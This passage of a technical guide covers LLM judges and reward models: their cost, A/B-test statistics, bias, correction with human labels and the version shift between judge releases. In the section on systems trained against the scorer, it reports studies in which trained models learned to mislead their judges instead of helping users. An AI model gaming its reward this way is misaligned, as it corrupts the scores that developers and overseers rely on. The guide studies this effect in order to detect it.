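|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
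| Length of the training run | 8.9 hours | 11.2 hours |
| Trained model's score | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The probe used 10.7 times less judging time, but the whole run was only 1.26 times faster because judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training also took time. The probe's model has 4.7 times fewer parameters, which probably accounts for much of the difference in judging time.

The model scored 0.232 before training, so both scorers helped. The probe's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the final answers. Xie and colleagues also asked people to compare answers, but only those from the probe-trained model and the untrained one.

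A more accurate scorer did not always produce a better model. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o's labels slightly better than the small probe did, but the model trained with it scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly the same high reward to too many answers, so GRPO had little difference in reward to learn from.

The labels for the small probe cost about $2.43. Most of a fixed cost like $20,000 would therefore be people's time or human labels, at least when another model can do the labelling. The probe may need new labels when the material changes. A probe trained on science questions had an F1 of 0.718 on medical questions, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical questions.

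### More votes or a stronger model?

Averaging several scores from a cheap untrained judge can make it more accurate than an expensive one. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Ryan Lail and Luke Markham tested this on 1,753 RewardBench 2 questions, with reasoning switched off. Each judge rated four responses per question from 1 to 10, and it was counted as correct if the right response got the highest average. They also tried adding one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for that type of question, such as valid steps in maths.

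| Judge | Votes | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight votes cost only five times as much as one because Lail and Markham count the input once. By the formula above, output must have been about 57% of the cost of a single call. Haiku's eight votes would cost more than 1.3 if they required eight separate calls. Three votes gave about 70% of the improvement, so they are often better value.

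Part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties. Whole-number ratings often tie, and Lail and Markham count every tie as an error. A single GPT-5.4 call produced ties on 20.4% of questions, compared with 4.5% for eight votes. Choosing at random between tied responses could have raised the single call's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, so voting may have improved the model's judgment less than the table suggests. A team that can read the judge's token probabilities could avoid most ties with one call.

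Sending only uncertain responses to a stronger model worked less well than using the small model alone. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 mini score each response eight times and used GPT-5.4 when those scores varied widely. One version reached 74.9% accuracy at a relative cost of 1.6, while the small model's eight scores alone reached 79.2% at 1.2. Variation in the scores didn't reliably identify errors, and replacing the score of one response out of four rarely changed the winner. Wu, Zhang and colleagues had more success with a similar idea, probably because their model checked its confidence after a single token, before it had used much compute.

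Newer prices have changed the calculation. Haiku 4.5 costs only half as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, so eight Haiku assessments of a refund reply would cost about 2.4 times as much as one from Sonnet, even with the input counted once. Eight from GPT-6 Luna would cost about a quarter as much as one from Sonnet, but Lail and Markham's tests predate Luna.

### Are generative reward models cheaper?

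People who call generative reward models cheaper are usually comparing a small trained model on a team's own machines with a large hosted one. Training a model to score doesn't change what each token costs to produce, so an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 616 tokens costs the same to run with or without that training. The table leaves out fixed costs and uses prompts averaging 914 tokens, taken from Yuan and colleagues' timings.

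| Scorer | Tokens written | Votes | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held 8B model, trained or not | 616 | 5 | $3,080 |
| Held 8B model, trained or not | 616 | 1 | $620 |
| Held 8B model, trained or not | 50 | 1 | $130 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, batch price | 616 | 1 | $3,990 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, batch price | 10 | 1 | $960 |
| GPT-6 Luna, standard price | 616 | 1 | $400 |
| GPT-6 Luna, standard price | 10 | 1 | $100 |

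With the same output length and one vote, the held model costs less than a sixth as much as Sol. But if it writes long assessments and takes five votes, it costs three times as much as a short verdict from Sol. It is also more expensive than Luna at the same length unless the team can rent GPUs for less than about $1.30 an hour. So the claim is false as a general rule. Training saves money when the alternative is a large hosted judge and training makes a small model, a short verdict or a single vote accurate enough. No study here compared Luna's accuracy with a trained scorer's on the same pairs, so a team would have to test both on its own material.

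Even where training saves money, the cheapest trained scorer may not be generative. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a scalar model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 83.2% for the combined verdicts of several LLM judges. The judges did better on JudgeBench. Another Skywork model, built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 83.2% on the three tests that Wu, Zhang and colleagues used, only about one point below their own model on the same base. The Skywork model was trained on about 20 million annotations, compared with 20,000 examples for theirs. A team that downloads such a model doesn't pay for that training and may break even quickly. The team grading refund replies probably couldn't use one, though, because its scorer has to read the refund policy.

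## Using the scores in A/B tests

An A/B test of two AI systems gives both the same prompts and compares the scores of their answers. The team in the refund example might run its old instructions (version A) and its new ones (version B) on a thousand past customer messages, have a scorer grade all the replies, and adopt B if its average score is higher.

The term "A/B test" comes from live tests, in which a company shows each user one of two versions at random and measures what the users do, such as how often they write in again. A live test needs no scorer, but it exposes real users to a version that may be worse. A test on stored prompts is quicker and safer, and it can compare two replies to the same message, but it detects only differences that affect the score.

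### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the two replies to each prompt deserve grades that differ by some amount. Across all prompts these true differences average δ, which the test tries to estimate, and have a standard deviation of τ. The scorer adds noise with a standard deviation of σ to every grade. Averaging k votes on a reply cuts the variance of its noise to σ²/k, and a difference between two replies contains the noise of both, so each measured difference has a variance of τ² + 2σ²/k. Averaging over n prompts divides this by n:

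Var(mean difference) = (τ² + 2σ²/k) / n

Tests usually aim for 5% significance and 80% power. If the systems are equally good, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time, and if they differ by δ, it should detect this 80% of the time. These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so δ has to be 2.8 standard errors:

n = 2.8² × (τ² + 2σ²/k) / δ²

To detect a difference of 0.1 points with τ = 1, σ = 0.5 and one vote per reply, the team needs 7.84 × 1.5 / 0.01 = 1,176 prompts.

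| Votes per reply | Prompts | Total scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,176 | 2,352 |
| 3 | 915 | 5,490 |
| 5 | 863 | 8,630 |
| Unlimited | 784 | Unlimited |

Five votes save 313 prompts but take almost four times as many scores.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for resampling a system's answers instead of repeating the judge's votes. Repeating the votes reduces only the judge's noise. Variation between a chatbot's replies to the same prompt is part of τ, and only new replies can average it out.

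Using the same prompts for both systems makes the comparison more precise because some prompts are hard for both. By Miller's formula, if the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them prompt by prompt halves the variance of the estimated difference. Closely related prompts, such as ten rewordings of one refund complaint, add less information than their number suggests. MGSM, a maths benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. Miller found that the standard error was 1.9 times what it would be if all 2,500 were independent.

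Published rankings often include gaps that are too small to detect reliably with the number of prompts used, as Ayyagari found on two pairwise benchmarks. *evalci* (2026) reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in another public comparison were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### More prompts or more votes

With a fixed number of scores S = 2nk, the variance is 2(kτ² + 2σ²)/S, which rises with each extra vote per reply. If new prompts cost nothing, the best design is therefore one vote per reply on as many prompts as possible.

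Extra votes make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive. Let c_p be the cost of obtaining a prompt and both replies, and c_v the cost of scoring both replies once. The best number of votes is then

k = √((2σ²/τ²) × (c_p/c_v))

In the example, 2σ²/τ² is 0.5. For short chatbot replies, the two costs may be about equal, which would make one vote best. For an agent that works on each task for an hour, a new task might cost 200 times as much as scoring it once, and ten votes would be best.

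Votes also matter more when the two systems are very similar. If τ were 0.3 instead of 1, using five votes rather than one would reduce the number of prompts needed from 463 to 149. But if a team has only 500 prompts and τ is 1, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 0.153 points with one vote and 0.131 with five, and more votes can't bring it below 0.125.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. On a safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repetitions gained only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. In the paper's two applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and wording were 53–70% smaller than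 the corrected ones. These figures are for average scores, though. In a comparison of two systems, part of the difference between judges would cancel.

### Does the scorer's bias cancel?

People often defend a biased scorer on the ground that both systems face the same one. If the scorer's average bias is b_A on A's replies and b_B on B's, the test estimates

δ + (b_B − b_A)

A judge that marks every reply 1.5 points too low doesn't change the estimated difference between the two arms of an A/B test. Bias cancels this way only if it is equal in both arms. Using the same judge for both doesn't ensure that, because most biases depend on features of the replies, which can differ between arms.

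Even equal error rates don't leave a pass-or-fail comparison unchanged. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. Youden's J combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6, so a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 6. The better system still scores higher, but detecting the smaller gap takes nearly three times as many prompts if the scores vary as much as before.

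In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether bias cancels, using exam questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In maths, Gemma 3 was only 0.3 points ahead of Qwen, but 4.6 points behind by Mistral's marks. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead, but 12.7 points behind by Mistral's marks. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero in both subjects, so a team would have confidently picked the wrong system in biology. Mistral's J there was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, which is close to guessing.

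Longer answers can violate the premise in an ordinary product test. Suppose B's replies are longer than A's but no better, and the judge adds 0.1 points for the extra length. The test above has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, so it also has an 80% chance of wrongly showing B to be better. With 5,000 prompts, it would almost always do so. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of quality and bias combined, but it can't separate the two.

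Correcting scores for length is risky if longer answers are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that the correction helped on LLMBar, where length was misleading, but made it harder to find the best summaries in SummEval, where people had given longer summaries higher scores. A team can check its own judge for length bias by padding some of A's replies to B's length without adding content, then scoring them again.

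A judge might favor a related system, but the evidence doesn't show that it always does. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 as judge put Gemma 3, from its own family, behind by 11.5 points, nearly as much as the unrelated judge Mistral did. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared research agents from OpenAI and Google on 65 questions. Google's agent led by 7.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 3.9 with Google's own Gemini 3 Flash. Only the first gap was statistically significant, so the choice of judge could have decided the test, though the difference was the opposite of what self-preference would produce. These are only two comparisons, so using a judge from a third family is still a sensible precaution.

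A judge can also penalize a system for correct answers that the judge would get wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might be able to answer 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. System A gets those 80 right plus 10 more, and system B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. The judge marks an answer as correct if it agrees with its own, so it counts the extra correct answers as errors and accepts the answers that it and the system both get wrong. A scores 80 + 10 = 90 and B scores 80 + 5 = 85, although B is the better system.

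### Systems trained against the scorer

The premise is least plausible when developers trained one of the systems to score well on the same scorer. That training reinforces whatever raises the score, including outputs the scorer overrates, and the other system didn't receive it.

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen model with Gemini 3 Flash's rubric scores as the reward. On 81 prompts, the model's average score from Gemini rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039 (p = 0.032). When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses generated before and after training, the gain was 0.023 (p = 0.243).

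The smaller gain could mean that part of the improvement appeared only when Gemini was the judge, but it has other possible explanations. Rao and Callison-Burch had picked the best of ten saved versions of the model on the same 81 prompts, which tends to inflate the first figure. The second check changed both the responses and the judge. It also used too few prompts to reliably detect an effect of that size, which would take about 460. The result is compatible with a real improvement, with no improvement, and with some overfitting to the judge.

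Switching to a different judge may not reveal that a model has learned to mislead judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from judges that reasoned before their verdicts and from judges that did not. The training judges' scores rose in both cases. A stronger reference model eventually gave lower scores to the models trained with non-reasoning judges, which exposed the problem. Its scores rose for models trained with some of the reasoning judges, but their responses had become better at misleading judges, not at helping users. One trained model also did very well on a public benchmark that used a different judge.

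An average can also hide the loss of a whole category of answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judges' verdicts to train small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When tested on new questions after training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. "I don't know" scored half a point and a rejected answer scored zero, so a test with the same judge would probably count many of these refusals as improvements. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss. Training on the majority vote of five judges caused a similar loss, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

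A team can overfit to a scorer without training a model. If it tries twenty versions of a model's instructions and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects partly for luck and partly for the scorer's biases. Retesting the winner on new prompts corrects for the luck, but detecting the biases requires human labels or some other measure of quality.

### Correcting the scores with human labels

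Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have also labelled, then work backwards from the judge's pass rate:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 66% of A's replies and 72% of B's. Correcting for the judge's errors gives pass rates of (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6 = 60% for A and (0.72 − 0.3)/0.6 = 70% for B, so the gap is 10 points rather than 6.

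The correction adds uncertainty because the team has to estimate the judge's error rates. With labels for 100 good and 100 bad replies, the 95% interval for A is about 60% ± 8.4 points, even if the judge scores unlimited replies. Averaging 200 random human labels alone would give ± 6.8 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between chatbots, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval.

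The method allows the labelled sample to contain a different share of good replies from the test, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both. It is therefore tempting to label one set of replies and use it to correct both systems. Fiedler's results show why this can fail. Mistral Large was the judge, and the figures are Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
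|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Lee and colleagues' correction, shared labels | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| The same correction, labels for each system | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, labels for each system | −0.9 | +14.9 |

Correcting the scores with shared labels made both estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected, because dividing by a small J magnifies any difference in error rates between the systems. Using separate labels for each system removed most of the error in biology, but the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide.

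The last row uses a form of prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which estimates the judge's average error directly. In an A/B test, people grade both replies to a random sample of the prompts, and the team adds the average gap between human and judge to the judge's result:

estimate = judge's mean difference on the other prompts + mean of (human difference − judge's difference) on the labelled prompts

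Suppose the judge puts B ahead by 0.30 points on 5,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, the judge puts B ahead by 0.28 and people put it ahead by 0.08. The judge seems to overstate B's lead by 0.20, so the corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

PPI++ reduces the weight on the judge when the judge is a poor guide to human grades:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on the other prompts − judge's mean on the labelled prompts)

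Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and 0 ignores the judge. If human and judge differences both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.7, the best λ here is 0.67:

| Method | Estimated lead of B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 prompts | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| People alone, 200 prompts | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.22 |
| PPI | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| PPI++ | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.19 |

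The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the judge's bias. After correcting for that bias, the team can't yet rule out that the versions are equally good.

The labelled prompts have to be a random sample of those in the test. If people label only the close cases, or last year's replies, their average disagreement with the judge may not apply to the test as a whole. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which pairs of models people compare next.

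### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much a judge can contribute to such a correction. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, even unlimited judge scores are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times the existing labels. A correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of 1.96. In the refund example, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 784 labelled prompts without a judge and about 400 with one, however many prompts the judge scored.

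For pass-or-fail scores, they also prove that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the system gives good answers. This applies, for example, when a judge that is right 85% of the time grades a new system that is right 90% of the time. In their experiments the factor was usually below 2, often well below. It clearly exceeded 2 only when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

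The limit of 2 doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself, for example when the judge has the refund policy and the chatbot doesn't. It also doesn't directly cover a pairwise test of two similar systems, where each wins about half the time and the judge agrees with people more than half the time. The formula with ρ still applies to such a test. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, whichever system people prefer, ρ is 0.6 and the judge saves at most 36% of the labels. To save half the labels, the judge would need to agree with people on about 85% of pairs.

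A judge that usually agrees with people won't necessarily reduce the human labeling an A/B test needs. If people rate 95% of replies as good, a judge that passes every reply agrees with them 95% of the time but adds no information to the estimate. A team should therefore choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human labels on the team's own material.

### Ratings or pairs

A pointwise test estimates the average difference in quality between two systems, and a pairwise test estimates how often one beats the other. The two tests can favor different systems. If system B is better by 0.2 points on 60% of prompts and worse by 1 point on the other 40%, it wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average score is 0.28 points lower. For refund replies, pointwise scores may be the better choice because a few serious mistakes may matter more than many small improvements.

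Pairwise verdicts also discard the size of each difference. If the true differences follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 in B's favour and a standard deviation of 1, B is better on 54% of prompts. A perfect pairwise judge would need about 1,230 prompts to detect that B is better, while a perfect pointwise judge would need 784. Real pointwise judges may lose this advantage if they miss small differences, as Zheng and colleagues warned, or give many tied ratings. A short pilot with both methods on the same prompts would show which one detects human-labelled differences more reliably.

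Pointwise and pairwise tests take the same number of calls to compare two systems, since a pairwise judge should see each pair in both orders. Adding a version C takes fewer calls with a pointwise test, because the team can score only C's replies and reuse the scores of A and B, as long as the scorer has not changed.

LLM judges suit A/B tests that a team has to set up quickly, or whose criteria change from one test to the next. With a hosted judge, the team should score A and B in the same period and in mixed order, so that any change by the provider affects both.

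A generative reward model is more attractive for a team that runs many similar tests and can keep the model's weights. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says fine-tuned judges are often preferred because they perform better at smaller sizes and resist common biases better. Comparisons with current frontier models don't consistently support either advantage, so the team should measure its scorer's correlation with human labels before relying on it. If a scorer supplied training rewards for A or B, the team should not use it to compare them.

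Scalar reward models need only one score per reply, but their scores have no fixed scale, so a mean difference of 0.1 could be large for one model and trivial for another. The team can convert the score difference for each pair of replies into a predicted probability that B wins and average those probabilities, but it should check them against human choices first. These models are better suited to tests of general qualities than to tests that depend on specifics such as the refund policy.

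## Tracking progress when the scorer itself changes

An A/B test can score both versions in the same week with the same scorer. A chart of progress over a year is harder, because the team scores each month's replies when they are new, and the scorer may have changed since the month before. In an invented example, the team in the refund case sees its average score jump in June:

| Average score | March | April | May | June | July |
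|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each month's new replies (the team's chart) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| March replies scored again, if the chatbot improved | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| March replies scored again, if the judge became more lenient | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Averaging over many replies removes most of the noise, which leaves

change in average score = change in quality + change in the judge's bias

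Scoring the March replies again in June separates a change in the judge from a change in reply quality. The quality of those replies is fixed, so if their average rises by 0.6, the judge has changed. Scoring more new replies can't separate the two changes, because the chart gives only their sum. A change in scores that comes from replacing or updating the scorer while the outputs stay the same is called version shift.

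### Retirement dates

Users of hosted judges often have to switch because the provider retires the model. OpenAI set 26 March 2026 as the end date for gpt-4-1106-preview, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 instead. On OpenAI's current schedule, GPT-5 ends on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A team that switched to either model when the old one ended would need a third judge within ten months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its schedule lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for GPT-4.1, only three months before the end date.

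Published results also become harder to reproduce when a provider withdraws the judge model. Yagubyan measured flip rates with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI will remove from its standard interface on 14 January. It will remove GPT-5 and o3, the best LLM judges in Wang and colleagues' RewardBench 2 comparison, on 11 December. After those dates, researchers can rerun the tests with the same judges only if OpenAI lets them buy dedicated access, which it may do for some customers.

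OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model, so a judge made by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, which is a generative reward model, lasts only as long as GPT-4.1 does. From 6 January 2027, existing customers also won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs, so they can't train a replacement on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI also plans to shut down its hosted evaluation tools, including their graders, on 30 November 2026, so teams that use them will have to move their grading setup too.

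### Changes that nobody announces

A judge's scores can also change while the model's name stays the same. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) used Claude and Gemini as judges to test whether compressing a language model changes how it responds to stereotypes. A day after the first scoring, both judges scored 150 of the answers again. Of the 75 answers originally labelled as endorsing a stereotype, Gemini removed that label from 24, and it added the label to none of the other answers. Claude did not remove the label from any answers.

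Some of those 24 changes could be noise, since Ferrara deliberately chose many answers with that label. But noise should also have moved a few answers the other way. The likely cause is the command-line program Ferrara used to reach Gemini, which updated itself between the two rounds and afterwards added about 520 tokens before Ferrara's prompt.

The change was large enough to create a false result. Ferrara later regenerated a moderately compressed Qwen model's answers and compared their new Gemini labels with the old Gemini labels for the uncompressed model. Compression now seemed to cut endorsement of stereotypes by 7.0 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in the original run. By Claude's labels, endorsement rose in both runs, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. The new run also used a different version of the serving software, but Claude's results were steady, so the Gemini judge is a more likely explanation.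 Choosing a dated model version would not have prevented this, because the client changed the prompt. Ferrara now uses one fixed client version with automatic updates turned off.

### Three kinds of version shift

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe the score that version v of a judge gives to a reply x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the reply on each criterion, w_v gives each criterion's weight, and b_v is a constant. The function g_v turns the total into a score. An update can change the constant, the weights or the function, and each change needs a different remedy.

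Suppose the old judge assesses refund replies for policy and courtesy, each from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The last three columns give the scores after three different updates:

| Reply | Policy | Courtesy | Old score | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous but wrong | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 7 |
| Curt but right | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 7 |
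| Curt and vague | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 7 |

If the scorer's origin moves so that b_v rises by 1, every score also rises by 1. Subtracting 1 from the new scores calibrates them to the old scale.

With the changed order, the weights are now 0.3 for policy and 0.7 for courtesy, so courtesy counts for more. Calibration can't fix this, because the courteous reply and the vague one both scored 4.1 with the old judge but score 6.9 and 2.9 with the new one, and no conversion table can turn 4.1 into both. The team has to rescore the old replies with the new judge or keep the old judge.

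If the new judge has lost resolution, g_v is almost flat and nearly every reply gets a 7. These scores contain too little information to convert, so the team should not use the new judge for this task.

### What real updates did

Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, taken from submissions to machine-learning conferences. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

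| Update | Average shift, in standard deviations | Kendall's τ | Change in the top 30% | Tied pairs under the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (uncertain) | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so the failure was in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the rubric restored part of the spread in scores, but changing the temperature did not. On code reviews, the new version scored more leniently but still separated good code from bad, so a team that checked the update only on code would have missed the failure.

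The 59% figure overstates the effect of the update. Mistral 3.1 was already so noisy that rerunning it changed 38% of its top 30%. The new version also produces so many ties that the selection depends heavily on how a program breaks them. In a later analysis that allows for this noise, Zhang and Yang estimate the update's own contribution at about 14 percentage points, compared with 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. That analysis also implies that only about 34% of Mistral's selection changed in total.

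Gemma's average score shifted little between versions, but Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. The order of the proposals also changed, which would not have happened if Gemma 4 had merely used more of the scale. The two versions' rankings had a τ of only 0.51, while repeated runs of the same version reached 0.70 for Gemma 3 and 0.82 for Gemma 4.

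The new Gemma was also the best judge in the study. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. An upgrade can therefore make scores more accurate but no longer comparable with the old ones.

Qwen's scores came closest to shifting by a constant amount. A conversion fitted on 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed 76% of the average shift. But even a conversion fitted on all 220 removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores changed. A team could use such a conversion to correct a monthly average, but not to predict the score the new judge would give a particular reply.

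It is hard to predict whether a new judge will score higher or lower than the old one. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than its smaller one. On Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, Llama 4 Maverick graded 70 points lower than Llama 3.3.

Upgrades don't reliably make judges more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. After correction for multiple tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

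Switching between MiniMax releases could still disturb a team's chart. Two judges that are each right on 80% of pairs can disagree on 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different pairs. The study's significance test compares the number of pairs that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new one got right, so changes in opposite directions cancel.

### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs that a team scores again and again to detect changes in the scorer. Building and using one takes five steps:

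1. Choose stored replies that resemble the current ones and cover the full range of quality, including borderline cases.
2. Have people grade them, and keep them out of any training or prompt tuning.
3. Score each one several times with the current judge. This gives a baseline and shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
4. Score them again on a fixed schedule, and before any planned switch, with the same prompt, client and parser.
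5. Compare the new scores with the baseline.

For the last step, Zhang and Yang propose three checks in a fixed order. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates sound work from flawed work, the team should not use that judge. If the old and new judges' rankings agree less than rankings from repeated runs of either judge, the team should rescore its old outputs or keep the old judge. If only the pass-or-fail decisions have changed, on more than 10% of the anchors, calibration is enough.

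The procedure takes about 200 calls. In tests, 24 anchors were usually enough to reach the same diagnosis as the full set of 48 if the judge was working normally. The anchors were less reliable for measuring the size of a shift. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of decisions changed. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and 33% of decisions changed. Calibrating on the anchors reduced the share of changed decisions on those proposals to 19%.

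The three kinds of shift also overlap more than the procedure suggests. Zhang and Yang prescribe calibration for the GPT update, but by their second check the order of the anchors had changed too, because the old and new rankings agreed less well (τ = 0.85) than repeated runs of either version did (0.89 and 0.92).

The number of anchors a team needs depends on the size of the shift it wants to detect. If the change in an anchor's score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the formula for A/B tests gives 7.84 × 0.8² / 0.2² ≈ 126 anchors for an average shift of 0.2 points, and about 500 for 0.1. The team can detect the shift from the baseline scores alone, but it needs the human grades to find out whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

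### Was it the system or the judge?

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns an anchor set into a continuous monitor. A cheap judge scores every new item and a strong judge scores a sample of them, and a statistical test raises an alarm if quality falls. After every fifth item, the strong judge also scores one of 200 anchors. With scores and human grades on a scale from 0 to 1, Li calculates the gap

g = (judge's score − human grade + 1) / 2

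and compares it with the average gap at the start, g₀. A drop in the quality of the system can't affect g, because the anchors are old outputs with fixed grades.

The test works like a series of bets that the judge has become more lenient. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ(g − g₀)

where λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1, so the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A second series bets that the judge has become harsher. With five criteria there are ten series, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs and however often the team looks at it.

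Suppose g₀ is 0.50, every new gap is 0.56 and λ is 0.8. Each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.048, so the wealth passes 100 after 99 anchors, or about 495 items. Real gaps vary between anchors, so the time to an alarm varies too.

The monitor blames the judge if the anchors raise an alarm before the system alarm or within a set number of items after it. It blames the system only if that waiting period passes without an anchor alarm. Li tested it on simulated streams of 1,200 items built from real judge scores, with the change at item 300. The results with 200 anchors were:

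| What changed | Correct result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge got a stricter prompt | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| The system got worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | No alarm | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

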